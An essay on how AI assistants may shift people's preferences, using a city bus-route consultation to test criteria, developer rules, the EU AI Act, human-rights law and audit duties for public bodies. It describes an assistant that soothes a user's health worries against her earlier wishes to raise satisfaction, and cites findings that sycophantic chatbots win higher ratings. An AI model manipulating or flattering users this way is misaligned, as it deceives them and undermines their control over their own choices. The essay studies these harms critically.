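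Bounded influence is the easiest to express in numbers. At each step, an investigator measures the gap between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under the baseline. Every gap must stay below one limit, and the sum of the gaps must stay below another. Suppose that in each of six monthly surveys, a resident would rate the new route 5.0 without the assistant and 5.2 with it. Each gap is 0.2, which is below a limit of 0.5, but the sum is 1.2, which is above a limit of 1.

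Kanwal and Tran leave the limits and the baseline open and say that other sets of criteria are possible. They suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one, since a tutor is supposed to change students. They also want stricter requirements for systems with more influence, so a spelling corrector would need less scrutiny than an AI companion someone talks to every day.

The criteria don't cover homogenisation, because each applies to one person's path. Five residents could each shift their views a little, on good evidence and without regret, and still end up with the same proposal. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that group effects don't reduce to effects on individuals, but they offer no criterion for group effects. A city would have to add one, such as a limit on how many rare proposals may disappear compared with a group that had no assistant.

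### Two cases: a false belief and a popular default

Suppose a resident opposes the new bus route because she thinks it will close her local stop. The assistant shows her the published plan, which keeps the stop open, and she drops her objection. Her belief is now more accurate, she can check the plan herself, and she will probably be glad to have seen it.

Even this case is a problem for two of the tests. The resident's view changed completely in a minute, so a strict limit on speed would forbid the correction. Choosing the right baseline solves this, because if a council officer would have shown her the same plan, the assistant has added almost nothing. The test that requires approval from every version of a person is harder to satisfy. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so the version of her that still believes her stop will close must also approve, and she may not want anyone to talk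 her out of opposing the route.

The correction is also less acceptable if the assistant corrects only the errors that count against the route. Every statement could be true, and every belief it changes could become more accurate, while the overall effect still favours one side. An auditor should therefore present the assistant with false beliefs that favour each side and compare how often it corrects each kind.

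Now suppose the assistant fills in "more frequent buses" by default because that is the most popular request, and residents can change it. Nothing the assistant says is false. People who wanted more frequent buses save time, and others learn what their neighbours think. But the assistant doesn't know what each resident wants, so the default fails the requirement to keep options open. It may also fail the coherence requirement for a night-shift worker, who needs a bus at 4 a.m. more than an extra one at noon.

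The default also distorts the evidence of what residents want. Suppose 49% of residents would have asked for more frequent buses, and 70% of all residents leave the default in place whatever they wanted. The city will then record about 85% support, which seems to justify the default. If two residents would have proposed using idle school buses, there is about an even chance that neither of them does. Because a consultation is meant to find out what people want, the box should start empty, though a popular default is reasonable for choices like the font of a letter.

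### When the AI also produces the approval

Reflective endorsement has a weakness, since an AI that can change what people want can also change what they approve of. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant instead soothes her worries about her health because this makes her more satisfied. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

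Ratings from real users give some support to this worry. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted overly agreeable chatbots more and rated them higher. In another study they cite, users gave higher ratings to conversations that could draw them into false beliefs or acting against their own values. A high satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant's influence was acceptable.

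The best reply is to ask for approval under conditions the AI doesn't control. Before people use the assistant, a city could ask them what kinds of influence they would accept. Weeks later, it could show them their original words, explain how the assistant had steered them, let them hear the best opposing case from someone else, and ask again. Approval given after these steps counts for much more than a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. Endorsement is also only one of the five criteria, so an assistant that wins approval by deceiving people still fails on epistemic integrity.

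Someone who has used an assistant every day for years may still judge even its critics by standards it helped to form. But parents, schools and newspapers also shape the standards by which people judge them, and no one's standards are free of outside influence. A city can, however, check whether the influence was open, whether people could get other views, and whether they could easily stop using the assistant.

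### What developers have written down

AI companies can act on these questions fastest because they control how models behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, includes a test for manipulation that resembles the reply above. Influencing someone in a way Claude "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or that the person would be upset to discover, is a warning sign. On political and social questions, Claude should by default "engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives" and avoid volunteering its own opinions.

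Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off some of these defaults. Anthropic's examples include balanced perspectives on controversial topics, which a business might switch off to provide one-sided content for debate practice. A city that buys a consultation tool should therefore ask to see the supplier's instructions to the model.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Human agency is one of five values in the October 2026 version, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), which quotes the new text at length, reports that a model undermines a person's agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really'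 wants". Under the new text, a model should help people reflect without treating its prediction of their conclusion as a decision they have made. On variety of views, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, mentioned "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

The new version also has a section on using context, including memories of past conversations, to work out what people want. This could help a model understand an unusual request, but it could also hold people to their past preferences, as with the resident who once said she never takes the bus. According to Mowshowitz, the guidance is that the model should not overgeneralise from a user's history.

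There is little public evidence of how well models follow these principles on autonomy and variety. OpenAI has said that its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Reuters report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Anthropic warns in its introduction to the online version of *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to report the differences. A separate guide, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, describes an Anthropic evaluation called Constitutional Adherence. Such an evaluation would reveal homogenisation only if it compared answers across many conversations.

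Independent experiments suggest that instructions don't guarantee the intended effect, though the experiments were not designed to test these documents. People's value priorities still shifted briefly when Rahman and colleagues told models not to advocate any values, and the meaning of essays still changed when Abdulhai and colleagues asked only for grammar corrections.

Legal scholars have also criticised what the constitution leaves out. An article excerpted in University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* argues that the constitution explains little about its role in training and avoids discussing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to helping people find information they can trust. A company that writes its own rules can also change them, so outsiders need other ways to enforce limits.

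### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union has banned the most serious kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, a system breaks the law if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
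3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its public authorities can be fined.

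A chatbot that suggests more frequent buses to everyone probably falls outside the ban, because the suggestion is neither hidden nor deceptive, and residents can read it and reject it. Significant harm is even harder to show, because the Act's introductory text mentions damage to health and financial interests, while the loss of an unusual proposal is a small harm spread across a whole city.

A lawyer could argue that the ban covers distortion the company didn't intend, because it includes the words "aim or effect". An assistant with secret instructions to promote the route comes closer to what the Act bans, especially since most people in the autocomplete experiments didn't notice the slant. But the lawyer would still have to show significant harm from a bus consultation. The Act can therefore stop some deliberate manipulation, but it offers little protection against a gradual, unplanned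 narrowing of ideas.

### Freedom of thought and opinion

Human rights law sets broader limits, mainly on governments. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion in Article 18. Article 19 protects the right to "hold opinions without interference" and the freedom to seek, receive and share ideas of all kinds.

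The treaty allows governments to restrict expression by law when this is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting public order or other people's rights, but it never allows them to restrict freedom of thought or the right to hold an opinion. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, adds that people must be free to change their opinions whenever and for whatever reason they choose. Keeping someone's views fixed could therefore be as much of a problem as changing them.

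What counts as interference is less clear. Coercion does, but ordinary argument can't, because then all political campaigning would violate the treaty. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested assessing the cases in between by considering whether people consented, whether anyone concealed the influence, how unequal the parties' power was, and whether harm resulted.

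By these standards, a city would find it hard to defend making residents use a secretly slanted assistant. An optional chatbot that gives everyone similar ideas would be much easier to defend. The treaty binds states, not companies, although states must also protect people from abuses by others. Enforcement is also slow. Individuals can complain to the committee only if their country has accepted that procedure, and no court directly enforces the committee's findings. The treaty is most useful to a city that is designing a consultation, as a reason to keep AI optional and its role visible.

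### Four duties for public bodies

A public body can adopt stricter rules than the law requires. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI in public deliberation should help people choose without choosing for them, and that everyone should have an equal chance to be heard. They also warn that a system can be open about how it works and still manipulate people, so disclosure alone isn't enough. Four duties would put these principles into practice.

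**A route without AI.** Residents should be able to reply on paper, by phone or in a plain web form, and people should read these replies. This protects anyone who distrusts chatbots or gives up on them, and it keeps some replies free of influence from the city's own assistant. But this route costs money, and pushing residents toward it could be unfair. AI can translate and help people who struggle to write, so the city could lose the views of those who need that help. Some people will also paste in text from their own chatbot. And because residents choose their route, comparing the two sets of replies can't replace a randomised trial. Offering this route is still worth the cost if both routes are easy to find and the city gives both sets of replies equal weight.

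If the city publishes the original comments, anyone can check whether a summary left out a proposal, and the resident who made it can point to her own words. US agencies already publish most comments on proposed rules. But publication can expose people, especially in a small town where neighbours can recognise a story without a name, so residents with unpopular views may keep quiet. AI companies may also train on the published comments. The city can remove identifying details, let people opt out of publication, and give auditors confidential access to whatever it withholds. It should also link each point in the summary to the comments behind it and list the proposals that the summary leaves out.

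A second model may include a proposal that the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how the city combines the results. Suppose each of three models has a 40% chance of including a particular rare proposal, independently of the others. If the city keeps every proposal that any model includes, the chance of keeping this one rises to 78%. If it keeps only those that at least two models include, the chance falls to 35%, which is worse than using one model. Real models often omit the same proposals, so the gain would be smaller than in this example. Using several models also costs more and lets officials pick the summary they like best. The city should commit in advance to keeping every proposal that any model includes, and have a person remove the errors.

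**Independent audits.** Neither the city nor its supplier has much reason to publicise a failure, so an outsider should plant unusual proposals and count how many survive. The Dutch data protection authority's test of voting advice shows that a public body can run such a check without the companies' help. But audits cost money, and an auditor who depends on the supplier for future work may be lenient. A supplier can also prepare for a test it knows about, and a model update can make earlier results irrelevant. Several cities could share the cost of one auditor, who would change the planted proposals each time and repeat the test after major updates. For a minor consultation, such as one on the colour of bus shelters, it would be enough for a member of staff to read a sample of replies.

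A city with little money should start by keeping and publishing the original comments, because auditors and residents need them to show what the AI left out. It can make the duties enforceable by writing them into its contract with the supplier, along with the right to test the system and to end the contract if the system fails. Courts can also help. In England, for example, a judge can overturn a decision if the public body failed to consider the responses to its consultation conscientiously, and a published comment missing from the summary would be useful evidence.
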